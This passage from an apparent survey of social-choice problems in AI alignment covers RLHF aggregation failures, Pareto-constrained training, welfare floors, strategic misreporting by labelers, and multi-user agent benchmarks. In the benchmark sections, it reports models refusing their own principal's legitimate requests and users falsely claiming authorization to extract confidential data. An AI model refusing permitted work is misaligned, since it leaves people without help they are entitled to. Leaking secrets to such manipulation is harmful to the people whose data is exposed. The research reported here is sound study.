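When labelers always pick the answer they prefer, the trained model acts like a random dictatorship that draws a new dictator for each question, which ignores how strongly each labeler prefers an answer. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only labelers and label equally often. On workshop questions, the first answer is worth 4 units more than the second to Alice and 3 units less to Bob. On kitchen questions, the first answer is worth 2 units more to Bob and 1 unit less to Alice. The labels split evenly on both topics, so the trained model picks at random.

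Alice and Bob would both do better if the model gave the first answer three-quarters of the time on workshop questions and always on kitchen questions. Over one question of each kind, Alice would gain 0.25 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and Bob would gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25. Pooled training doesn't find this Pareto improvement because the labels don't record which topic matters more to whom.

### Ranking against a unanimous preference

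Pooling can also fail when everyone agrees. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that standard reward fitting can violate weak unanimity, a condition from voting theory that they call Pareto optimality. It requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option must rank higher.

Their construction starts with three answers, which Alice, her sister and Bob might, for example, score on detail and warmth. Each sister values an answer at the sum of its detail and warmth scores. Bob finds detail tiresome and doesn't care about warmth, so he values an answer at the negative of its detail score. The table gives both scores relative to answer C.

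| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to each sister | Value to Bob | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.47 |

The three people compare A, B and C equally often, and the sisters outvote Bob every time. The reward model adds a fixed number of points for each unit of detail and each unit of warmth. The best fit spaces the three answers evenly, 0.47 points apart. A differs from B only by a unit of detail, so that unit is worth 0.47. B differs from C by a unit of detail and a unit of warmth, but the gap is still 0.47, so warmth is worth nothing.

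Answer D is less detailed than C and much warmer. All three people prefer D to C, but the model scores D lower. The fitted score is Bob's utility multiplied by −0.47, although Bob supplied a third of the labels. Any positively weighted sum of the three utilities would have ranked D above C.

Nobody compared D with C in this example, but Ge and colleagues show that missing data does not explain the error. They add a near copy of each of the first three answers, place the copy of C so that everyone slightly prefers it to C, and include every comparison in the data. The copies are so close to the originals that they barely change the best fit, and the error remains. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the published proof, but the theorem holds once it is corrected. The theorem covers a broad family of convex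 loss functions as well as Bradley-Terry. The two misranked answers are almost identical, however, so picking the wrong one would do little harm here.

The theorem also assumes that scores are linear in a fixed set of features. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that if a reward model could give every answer its own score, the fit would behave like the Borda rule. When every pair is compared equally often, that rule ranks answers by how often they win, and it respects unanimous preferences.

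*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the failure persists with more flexible reward models, both polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards, within suitable limits on their parameters. For each size of model, the paper constructs a set of answers on which the model fails. This doesn't establish how often the failure occurs in the far larger reward models that companies use.

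They attribute this to disagreement among labelers, which limits the gaps in scores. When labelers contradict each other, each large gap worsens the fit by making some of the labels look very unlikely. The fit therefore reserves large gaps for comparisons that are common or that involve very different answers. A rare comparison may not get the gap it needs, even if everyone agrees on it.

This suggests choosing the comparisons more carefully. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards can respect unanimity in an idealized setting where the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point in every direction equally often. Ge and colleagues instead replace the fitting rule. Their rule fills the ranking from the top, favoring answers that win the most majority contests, but never ranks against a unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues keep a linear score and add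 a penalty for each unanimous or majority preference it violates. On real data from group deliberations, this reduced violations by 16.12% compared with Bradley-Terry.

### How much average welfare pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues look at average utility instead. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person picks x over y with probability

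1/(1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y)))

where β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x about 99% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose just under 20% of people value answer *a* at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value *a* at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At β = 5, a member of the majority still picks *a* about 38% of the time, because the difference matters little to them. Overall, every answer, including *a*, wins half its comparisons. With enough other answers, no method can identify *a* much better than by guessing, even though *a* has an average utility of about 0.2 and the others about 0.08.

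The general lower bound is (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The table gives approximate worst cases for large β.

| Method | No limit on changing the model | Model must stay close to its starting version |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least β/2 | at least β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | between β and β²/4 | grows exponentially with β, or has no limit |

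*Nash learning* skips the reward model and looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy the developer would allow. Those policies include the one with the highest average utility, so the policy Nash learning finds can't have a much lower average utility.

RLHF does much worse in the last column because its scores can misrank the answers it has to choose between. Suppose β = 10 and there are three answers. Most people value a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which almost always wins. However, b beats c slightly more often than a does because of the few people who prefer b, so b gets a higher score than a. If the starting model hardly ever writes c and the trained model has to stay close to it, training can only shift the model between a and b. It shifts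 the model to b, which has an average utility of 0.0002, compared with 0.1 for a.

These are worst cases, and this one arises only when labelers spend most of their time on an answer that the starting model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the answers labelers compare are sampled from the model.

### Steps that improve every objective

A developer can apply a Pareto constraint at each step of training, when the model's parameters change slightly. Each objective has a *gradient*, a list of how fast the objective rises as each parameter increases. Multiplying each entry in the gradient by the step's change to that parameter, then adding the results, gives the step's approximate effect on the objective. The constraint allows only steps for which this total is positive for every objective.

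Suppose a model has two parameters, and its two objectives have gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1). Adding them gives the direction (2, 1). Moving in this direction raises the first objective at a rate of 3 × 2 = 6, but changes the second at a rate of −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1. A developer who maximizes the sum would therefore harm the second objective.

The weighted averages of the two gradients lie on the straight line between them, and the shortest is (3/17, 12/17). Moving in that direction raises both objectives at a rate of 9/17. The shortest vector improves every objective whenever it isn't zero, because if it failed to improve one, moving it a little towards that objective's gradient would make it shorter. The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm*, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, moves in this direction.

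The step is still a weighted sum, with weights of 5/17 and 12/17 here, but the algorithm recalculates the weights each time. The equal gains depend on the units. If we double the scale of the second objective, the shortest vector changes. Both objectives still improve, as the constraint requires, but the first gains twice as much as the second in the original units.

No step improves every objective when some weighted average of their gradients is zero. This happens with gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but it can also happen when no two gradients are exact opposites. With gradients (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), any step that helps the second and third objectives lowers the first parameter, which harms the first objective. The shortest weighted average of the gradients is then zero, so training stalls.

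Each step is compared with the latest version of the model, so each improvement raises the minimum for the next one. Where training stalls depends on where it started and the route it took. The resulting model may not be Pareto-optimal, because gradients describe only its immediate surroundings. A model that is better on every objective could exist a little further away, beyond a region where performance on one objective is worse.

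### Tolerating temporary losses

Pareto-Lenient Consensus, a training method from *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, April 2026), is meant to cross such regions by letting some objectives get worse for a while if the others gain enough.

The method works on each *token*, the word or piece of a word that the model writes next. For each objective, training estimates the token's *advantage*, which is how much better things turned out than expected. Normally, a negative advantage counts against the token. Pareto-Lenient Consensus first calculates S, a weighted total of the other objectives' advantages. If S is zero or more, it multiplies the negative advantage by

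2/(1 + e^(S/τ))

where τ is a setting called the temperature. The larger the others' gain, the less the loss counts. If S is negative, the loss counts in full.

Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, with equal weights and τ = 0.5. The ordinary sum is negative, so training on it would discourage the token. Under the lenient rule, S is 1 and the multiplier is about 0.24, which shrinks the harmlessness loss to about 0.48, so training encourages the token. This would hold even if the loss were four times the gain, because the multiplier depends only on how much the other objectives gain. With only two objectives, the "coalition" that outweighs the losing objective is a single objective.

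Tan and colleagues prove that the lenient rule gives a nonzero step at a stall where gains and losses cancel. This step raises the weighted sum of the objectives if the sum curves upwards in the direction that the winning objectives favor. In a second theorem, they prove that training eventually settles, assuming that advantages shrink near the end so that the leniency fades. They acknowledge that the leniency might last much longer in practice, and suggest phasing it out on a schedule. Neither theorem guarantees that an objective will recover what it lost.

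In the main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to be helpful and harmless. Another language model then scored Llama's answers to 500 test prompts on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |
| GAPO (common-improvement steps) | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| Rewards in Context (target scores in the prompt) | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
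| Rewarded Soups (averages separately trained models) | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |

The lenient method beat common-improvement steps on both objectives, so leniency seems to have helped both in the end. A model trained on a single objective averaged 7.13, also slightly above GAPO, which fits the idea that strict steps get stuck early. The results were sensitive to the temperature, though. In a test with humor and helpfulness, the two scores totaled 2.68 at a temperature of 0.01, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1. The worst of the five temperatures tested was 0.5, which is the value listed in the paper's training settings.

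Pareto-Lenient Consensus drops the guarantee that no training step makes any objective worse. A temporary loss hurts nobody if the developer releases only the finished model, so the larger problem is that a loss may be permanent. The method does not check for this, though a developer could compare the finished model with the starting one and reject it if any objective had fallen.

### Objectives are not people

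Most training methods with "Pareto" in their name deal only with objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, not with principals. A change that improves every objective can still make some people worse off. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises Alice's rating of its helpfulness from 6 to 9 and lowers Bob's from 6 to 5. The average rises from 6 to 7, so a common-improvement step would accept the change even though Bob is worse off.

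Hollender and Kraiczy explain that they treat each principle, rather than each labeler, as a voter because one answer may often be better under all of a handful of principles, while unanimity becomes less likely with many labelers.

A developer could instead give each person their own objective. The developer would then have to record who made each choice and collect enough choices from everyone. If every training step had to improve every person's objective, training might stall very early, since two people with exactly opposite gradients are enough to block any change.

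### Floors for people

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this kind of stall by applying the constraint to the finished model. Their August 2026 paper measures each person's welfare against a model that picks at random between the two answers. A person is harmed if their welfare is negative, which happens when the model tends to choose the answer they like less on the questions they care about most.

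They summarize a model by its *impact*. For each question, they subtract one half from the model's probability of choosing the first answer, then multiply the result by the difference between the two answers' features. The impact is the average of these products over all questions. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the impact's entries. The impacts that models can reach form a convex shape with flat sides, much like the one Alamdari and colleagues used for proportional vetoes. Standard linear optimization software can then find the model that maximizes a weighted sum of people's welfare while keeping each person's welfare at or above a floor.

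If some model meets all the floors, the floors raise the weight of anyone who would otherwise fall below theirs, as the baseline did for the household robot. In the earlier example with workshop and kitchen questions, maximizing the equal-weight sum means always choosing the first answer, which gives Alice 1.5 and Bob −0.5. With floors of zero, the model gives the first answer to workshop questions only five-sixths of the time, so Alice gets 0.83 and Bob gets 0. This policy would also maximize the weighted sum if Bob's weight were a third larger than Alice's.

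A floor of zero can always be met, since the random model meets it. But a person can be above it and still be worse off than with the chatbot they already use. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest other floors, such as what each person would get from a random dictator, or the highest minimum that everyone can have at once.

The tests used human choices from four domains. A utility function fitted to each person's choices was used to calculate how the rules would affect them. The largest group was 2,387 annotators who had compared language model answers. By this calculation, the utilitarian sum, pooled RLHF and a random dictator each harmed some of them. With floors, nobody's calculated welfare fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped further as the floors rose.

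Pooled training resembles a random dictator when people choose consistently, so the dictator's results give some idea of what ignoring strength of preference costs. In theory, its total welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible, if a few people care enormously about something that most others mildly oppose. That pattern did not appear in the data, but the losses were still considerable:

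| Choices about | Welfare lost under a random dictator | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Language model answers | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

Most of the loss from the floors came from a few people whose floors were binding. If the developer removed one of them from the data, everyone else would gain, so developers have an awkward incentive to leave out the people who are hardest to please.

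The protection also depends on how well the developer knows each person's preferences. The annotators of language model answers made an average of 57 comparisons each, and the utilities fitted to those comparisons predicted about 75% of their other choices correctly. Someone whose preferences are estimated wrongly may fall below their floor without anyone noticing. Because a binding floor gives extra weight to whoever appears to be harmed, people may also have a reason to exaggerate their harm.

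## Assistants with several users and the problem of misreporting

A floor protects Bob only if the AI knows where the floor is. So far we have assumed that the household robot knows what each policy is worth to each person. A real robot would have to learn this by asking Alice and Bob or watching them, and both of them can influence what it learns.

### Overstated baselines and feigned objections

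Suppose the robot knows how much each person values P, Q and R but has to ask for their baselines. It chooses the policy or lottery with the highest equal-weight sum that keeps both people at or above the baselines they report. If no policy or lottery meets both reported baselines, they go without the robot. Both true baselines are 4.

| Alice reports | Bob reports | The robot's choice | Alice gets | Bob gets |
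|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Lottery over P and Q | 9.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | R | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | Lottery over P and Q | 9.25 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | Q | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | Nothing passes | 4 | 4 |

Bob gains three units by claiming 7. Alice gains nothing by lying to an honest Bob, but she may want to lie in self-defense. If she claims 8, Bob can get at most 5 by exaggerating. If both exaggerate too much, they lose a robot that would have helped them both.

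Under a unanimity rule, Bob can benefit from misreporting without giving a false number. Suppose the robot picks whichever of P, Q and R has the largest total among those both people accept. If both are honest, it picks Q. If Bob claims to object on principle to a robot that spends most of its day in a workshop, only R is left, and he gets 7 instead of 5. The robot can't easily distinguish him from someone like Gregg, whose objection is sincere, so overriding such objections to avoid rewarding dishonesty would also harm people who mean them.

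This trick doesn't work on a single proposal that somebody wrote without consulting either of them. If the choice is between Q and no robot, and Bob falsely says "no", he just loses the robot. But then whoever writes the proposal has to guess what both will accept.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even the sale of a single item runs into this problem. Suppose the buyer and the seller each know privately what the item is worth to them, and the ranges of possible values overlap. Without an outside subsidy, no procedure can make honesty the best strategy for both, leave neither expecting a loss, and complete every sale that would benefit both. An AI that relies on people's reports and promises that nobody will lose is therefore likely to miss some improvements.

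### Learning from what people do

The AI could watch people instead of asking them what they want. In an *assistance game*, a robot serves a person whose goals it doesn't know and learns them from the person's behavior. With one person this works well, because the person wants the robot to learn the truth. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. The robot tries to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs, but each person cares only about their own and may gain by misleading it.

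One common learning method makes the robot's behavior match the average of the demonstrations it has seen. Suppose Alice's demonstration includes two hours of cooking a day, and Bob would like the robot to cook for five. If he demonstrates five, the robot cooks for three and a half. If he demonstrates eight, it cooks for exactly five. With N people, the demonstration that gets Bob what he wants is

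N × (what Bob wants) − (the sum of the others' demonstrations)

which here is 2 × 5 − 2 = 8.

Real tasks have many features and limits on what anyone can demonstrate, so Bob may not be able to hit his target exactly. A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that a computer can still find his best demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect against misreporting. But Bob needs to know what the others demonstrated, and lying doesn't always help. In a test on a small grid, Fickinger and colleagues found that a person did best by being honest when paired with one partner but not when paired with another whose tastes were different.

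Allan Gibbard's theorems about voting also apply here. He called a procedure *straightforward* if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If people may have any preferences, a straightforward procedure that doesn't use chance must either let one person dictate the result or have only two possible results. One that uses chance must be a lottery over procedures in which either one person chooses from a menu or only two results are possible. Picking a dictator at random is straightforward, but weighted sums of inferred utilities and floors based on people's reports generally are not.

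### Making lies expensive

The remedy in the follow-up paper is to learn from work whose results people have to live with. A person then maximizes

β × (value of their own demonstration) + (value of what the robot does afterwards)

where β measures how much the demonstration itself matters to them. Suppose every outcome is worth a whole number of units between 0 and M. A misleading demonstration then costs at least β and gains at most M, so if β is greater than M, honesty is the best strategy under any procedure. Fickinger and colleagues call such an arrangement *collegial*, because people produce enough of the benefit through their own work.

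Bob now has to spend three extra hours cooking to get an extra hour and a half of cooking from the robot. That may deter him if the robot will cook only once, but one long day of cooking is well worth it to him if the robot will cook every day for years.

The condition is harder to meet when people are nearly indifferent, because β has to exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between a person's best outcome and any worse one. The earlier paper has a similar condition for people who take turns operating a robot before it makes one decision for the group. For example, if the best option is worth at most 10 to anyone and beats the next by more than 1, each person needs more than 20 turns. In the follow-up's grid test, the strategic person became honest only when β was above 100.

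Smaller consequences still reduce the incentive to misreport. Suppose three people choose among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties. One person values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for the second and third options respectively. An honest vote creates a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to the first person on average, while switching to the second option secures 0.4. If each person also receives the option they vote for, switching loses the first person 0.1 on that option and gains only about 0.07 on the group's choice. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, for utilities that add up to 1, this added consequence reduces the share of preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

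They apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its users, and in less than a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive remarks have consequences. That seems right about the pranksters, but employees hide honest opinions from their bosses, so consequences can also distort behavior.

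Even honest demonstrations can fail to show the robot which action has the highest total value. If one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle action has the highest total, but neither person will demonstrate it because it is nobody's favorite. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot reward each action only the first time a person chooses it. People who prefer earlier rewards will then choose actions from best to worst, which reveals their full ranking. Even with these rankings, the robot's choice among M actions can be worse than the best one by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of M.

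None of this reveals anyone's baseline. Bob's cooking shows which tasks he prefers, but not how good his life would be without the robot. If the baseline is the status quo, records from before the robot arrived would be harder to fake than a person's claim about it. But if the baseline is a future without AI, no such records exist.

### Labelers with an agenda

A labeler loses nothing by picking the worse of two chatbot answers, so β is in effect zero. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who each want the finished model to suit them. A training method is *strategyproof* if no labeler can gain by giving false labels, whatever the others do.

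They show that two existing methods fail this test. Suppose one labeler cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, and answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. Honest labels give A a total of 1 and B a total of 3/4. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes detail, A's total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so training favors B. The first labeler then gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, and the second gets nothing.

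With slightly different numbers, the same lie works against a method that maximizes the lowest utility, because it makes the liar appear to be the person whom A serves worst. Floors based on labels have the same weakness.

One labeler who misreports can make a system choose an answer that is worthless to everyone else. Suppose 100 labelers value each unit of detail at 1, and one more labeler mildly likes slang. Answer A has 10 units of detail. Answer B has no detail, a trace of slang and 10.1 units of emoji, which nobody cares about. If the method adds up the labelers' values and allows preferences as strong as 100 per unit, the labeler who likes slang can pretend to care that much about emoji. B then scores 1,010 and A scores 1,000, although B is worthless to 100 labelers and worth almost nothing to the one who misreported. Labelers can't state such numbers directly, but someone who always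 picks the answer with more emoji will appear to feel strongly about them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can destroy nearly all the benefit of training in this way. Their construction requires everyone else to have mild preferences and the limit on strength to be high enough for one person to outweigh them all. A lower limit would reduce the damage.

A strategyproof method can choose answers that are much worse for the labelers overall. Suppose each of 100 labelers has a personal favorite worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and another answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. The shared answer has a total value of 99, but a random dictator always picks somebody's favorite, with a total value of 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem to prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy. This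 is a worst case, and a random dictator lost far less value on the human choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyzed.

The proposed compromise replaces the average with a median. For each feature, such as detail, the developer estimates how much every labeler values it and uses the middle estimate. If three labelers value detail at 1, 2 and 7, the median is 2, and the third can't raise it by claiming 100. The method also evaluates each policy under the least favorable medians that fit the data. Errors in the estimates still allow some manipulation, but less as each labeler makes more comparisons, provided the comparisons cover everything the model might do.

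The guarantee also assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently. That may be roughly true of detail and warmth, but it isn't true of a robot's time, since an hour spent in the workshop can't be spent in the kitchen. The median is also a poor guide when opinions are lopsided. If 40% of labelers care a great deal about a feature and the rest don't care at all, its median value is zero. The method therefore resists exaggeration but doesn't guarantee minorities a minimum level of satisfaction.

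### Several people in one chat

Even when everyone is honest, an assistant has to keep track of who said what. Chat models usually read a conversation as messages from a system that sets the rules, a user and an assistant. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that this format has no separate role for a second user. Software typically puts several people's messages in the user role and labels them with names.

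They tested 26 models as assistants in a simulated company, where each employee had a job, a personality and a level of authority. There were three tasks:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. The model has to decide which instructions to accept, giving priority to higher authority and the company's goals, and then carry them out.
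- **Access control.** The model guards confidential information, such as salaries, and should reveal it only to authorized people. Others may claim false authorization or put pressure on the model.
- **Meetings.** The model collects people's availability over several turns and has to find a time that suits every required participant.

All scores in the table are out of 100. The first score combines the share of accepted instructions that were valid with the share of valid instructions that the model accepted.

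| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting secrets | Helping authorized users | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The stronger models were good at deciding whose instructions to follow. GPT-5.6-Sol hardly ever revealed a secret, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Some models protected secrets less well as conversations grew longer. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

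The first two tasks mostly test obedience to rules that someone else has set. The meeting task is closer to a unanimity rule, since one required participant's conflict rules out a time. Most models did worst on this task. Some failures were elementary, such as Llama-3-70B announcing a consensus after a participant had explicitly said that the time was impossible.

A further test suggests that having several principals caused much of the difficulty. Yang and colleagues kept the same calendars and requirements but had one organizer answer for everyone, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models tested. The absolute scores are less reliable because another language model played the participants, and replacing it with a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

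These participants had nothing to gain by lying about their calendars, and an assistant that loses track of their objections isn't ready to detect when other users misreport theirs.

### An agent that takes sides

Some agents serve one person while talking to another. Li and Shi give the example of an agent selling a used car. The owner asks for $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells the agent to keep that minimum secret. If a buyer would pay up to $14,000, any price between $12,000 and $14,000 leaves neither side worse off. A neutral mediator could choose any price in that range, but the seller's agent should try to get close to $14,000.

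*PrincipalBench*, the test that Li and Shi (2026) introduce in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, covers six kinds of failure:

- revealing a secret
- giving in to pressure
- hinting that the principal is eager or flexible
- putting a secret or a concession into a written document
- betraying a third party's confidence
- refusing the principal's own reasonable requests.

The last of these prevents an agent from scoring well by refusing everything.

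They tested 13 models on 36 situations, each with three sets of instructions. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of runs and one in 46%. The other three, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 54% to 75%, mostly because they refused legitimate requests. Most of the models are older, and language models played the opponents and judged the results. Li also works at Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind.

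Instructions to treat the other side as an untrustworthy stranger helped some models but could also lead the agent to refuse its own principal. This happened nine times in 12 cases designed to expose the problem, apparently because the agent mistook the principal for the opponent. Labeling each message with its intended reader reduced the refusals to three. The model had no reliable way to identify whom it was addressing, which resembles the cause that Yang and colleagues describe.

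Li and Shi found no training method or prompt that nearly eliminated both leaks and needless refusals, and they suspect a structural limit. But their evidence comes largely from models with eight billion parameters. On a different test, GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for protecting secrets and 92.9 for helping authorized users, which suggests that larger models can do fairly well at both.

Leaks also matter when one AI serves both the buyer and the seller. The AI needs to know the seller's minimum price, which is her baseline, in order to respect it. But if the AI might reveal that price, the seller has a good reason to overstate it, because the buyer could use it to bargain her down. Such misreporting makes a Pareto constraint hard to apply.

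### Rank instead of consent

OpenAI avoids much of this by ranking the parties in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October revision has OpenAI set the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this chain of command essentially unchanged from earlier versions.

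OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level and that the higher one takes priority in a conflict. A hard rule prohibits helping a user make a bomb, and neither users nor developers can override it. The policy against abuse is only a default, so the model will usually roast a user who asks for it. When instructions don't cover a situation, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to use judgment about people's intentions and values.

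People outside the conversation get some protection too. OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey users and developers except in certain categories, such as advice that helps someone carry out a violent act. The 2026 version lists care for the circumstances of those affected among its five values. But Mowshowitz notes that this version moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

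Ranked authority is very different from a Pareto constraint. If Alice outranked Bob and ordered P, the robot would follow P unless a hard rule forbade it, even if Alice gained almost nothing and Bob lost a great deal. Bob would end up at 1, and his baseline of 4 wouldn't affect the decision. He could refuse P under a unanimity rule, but under ranked authority he can only give instructions that Alice hasn't already overruled.

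In exchange, the system needs much less information. It doesn't have to estimate anyone's baseline or compare Alice's gains with Bob's losses, so neither can gain influence by exaggerating. This fits Gibbard's theorem, because within the hard rules the highest-ranking person who gives an instruction acts as a dictator. People now have an incentive to lie about their identity instead of their preferences, like the employees who falsely claimed authorization in the salary test. A developer can usually check someone's identity more easily than how much they dislike noise.

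Rank alone doesn't settle a dispute between two users at the same level. If Alice and Bob are both ordinary users of the robot, its developer has to rank one above the other or add another rule, such as a vote, a weighted sum or a guaranteed minimum for each.

Users who do badly under such a system can often stop using the product, which gives them a weak veto. A neighbor who hears their workshop through the wall can't leave so easily. Ranked authority protects the neighbor only if a rule covers the noise and nobody with enough authority overrides it. A Pareto constraint that counted the neighbor as a principal would rule out even a small loss to the neighbor, who could then get the workshop closed by exaggerating the noise.
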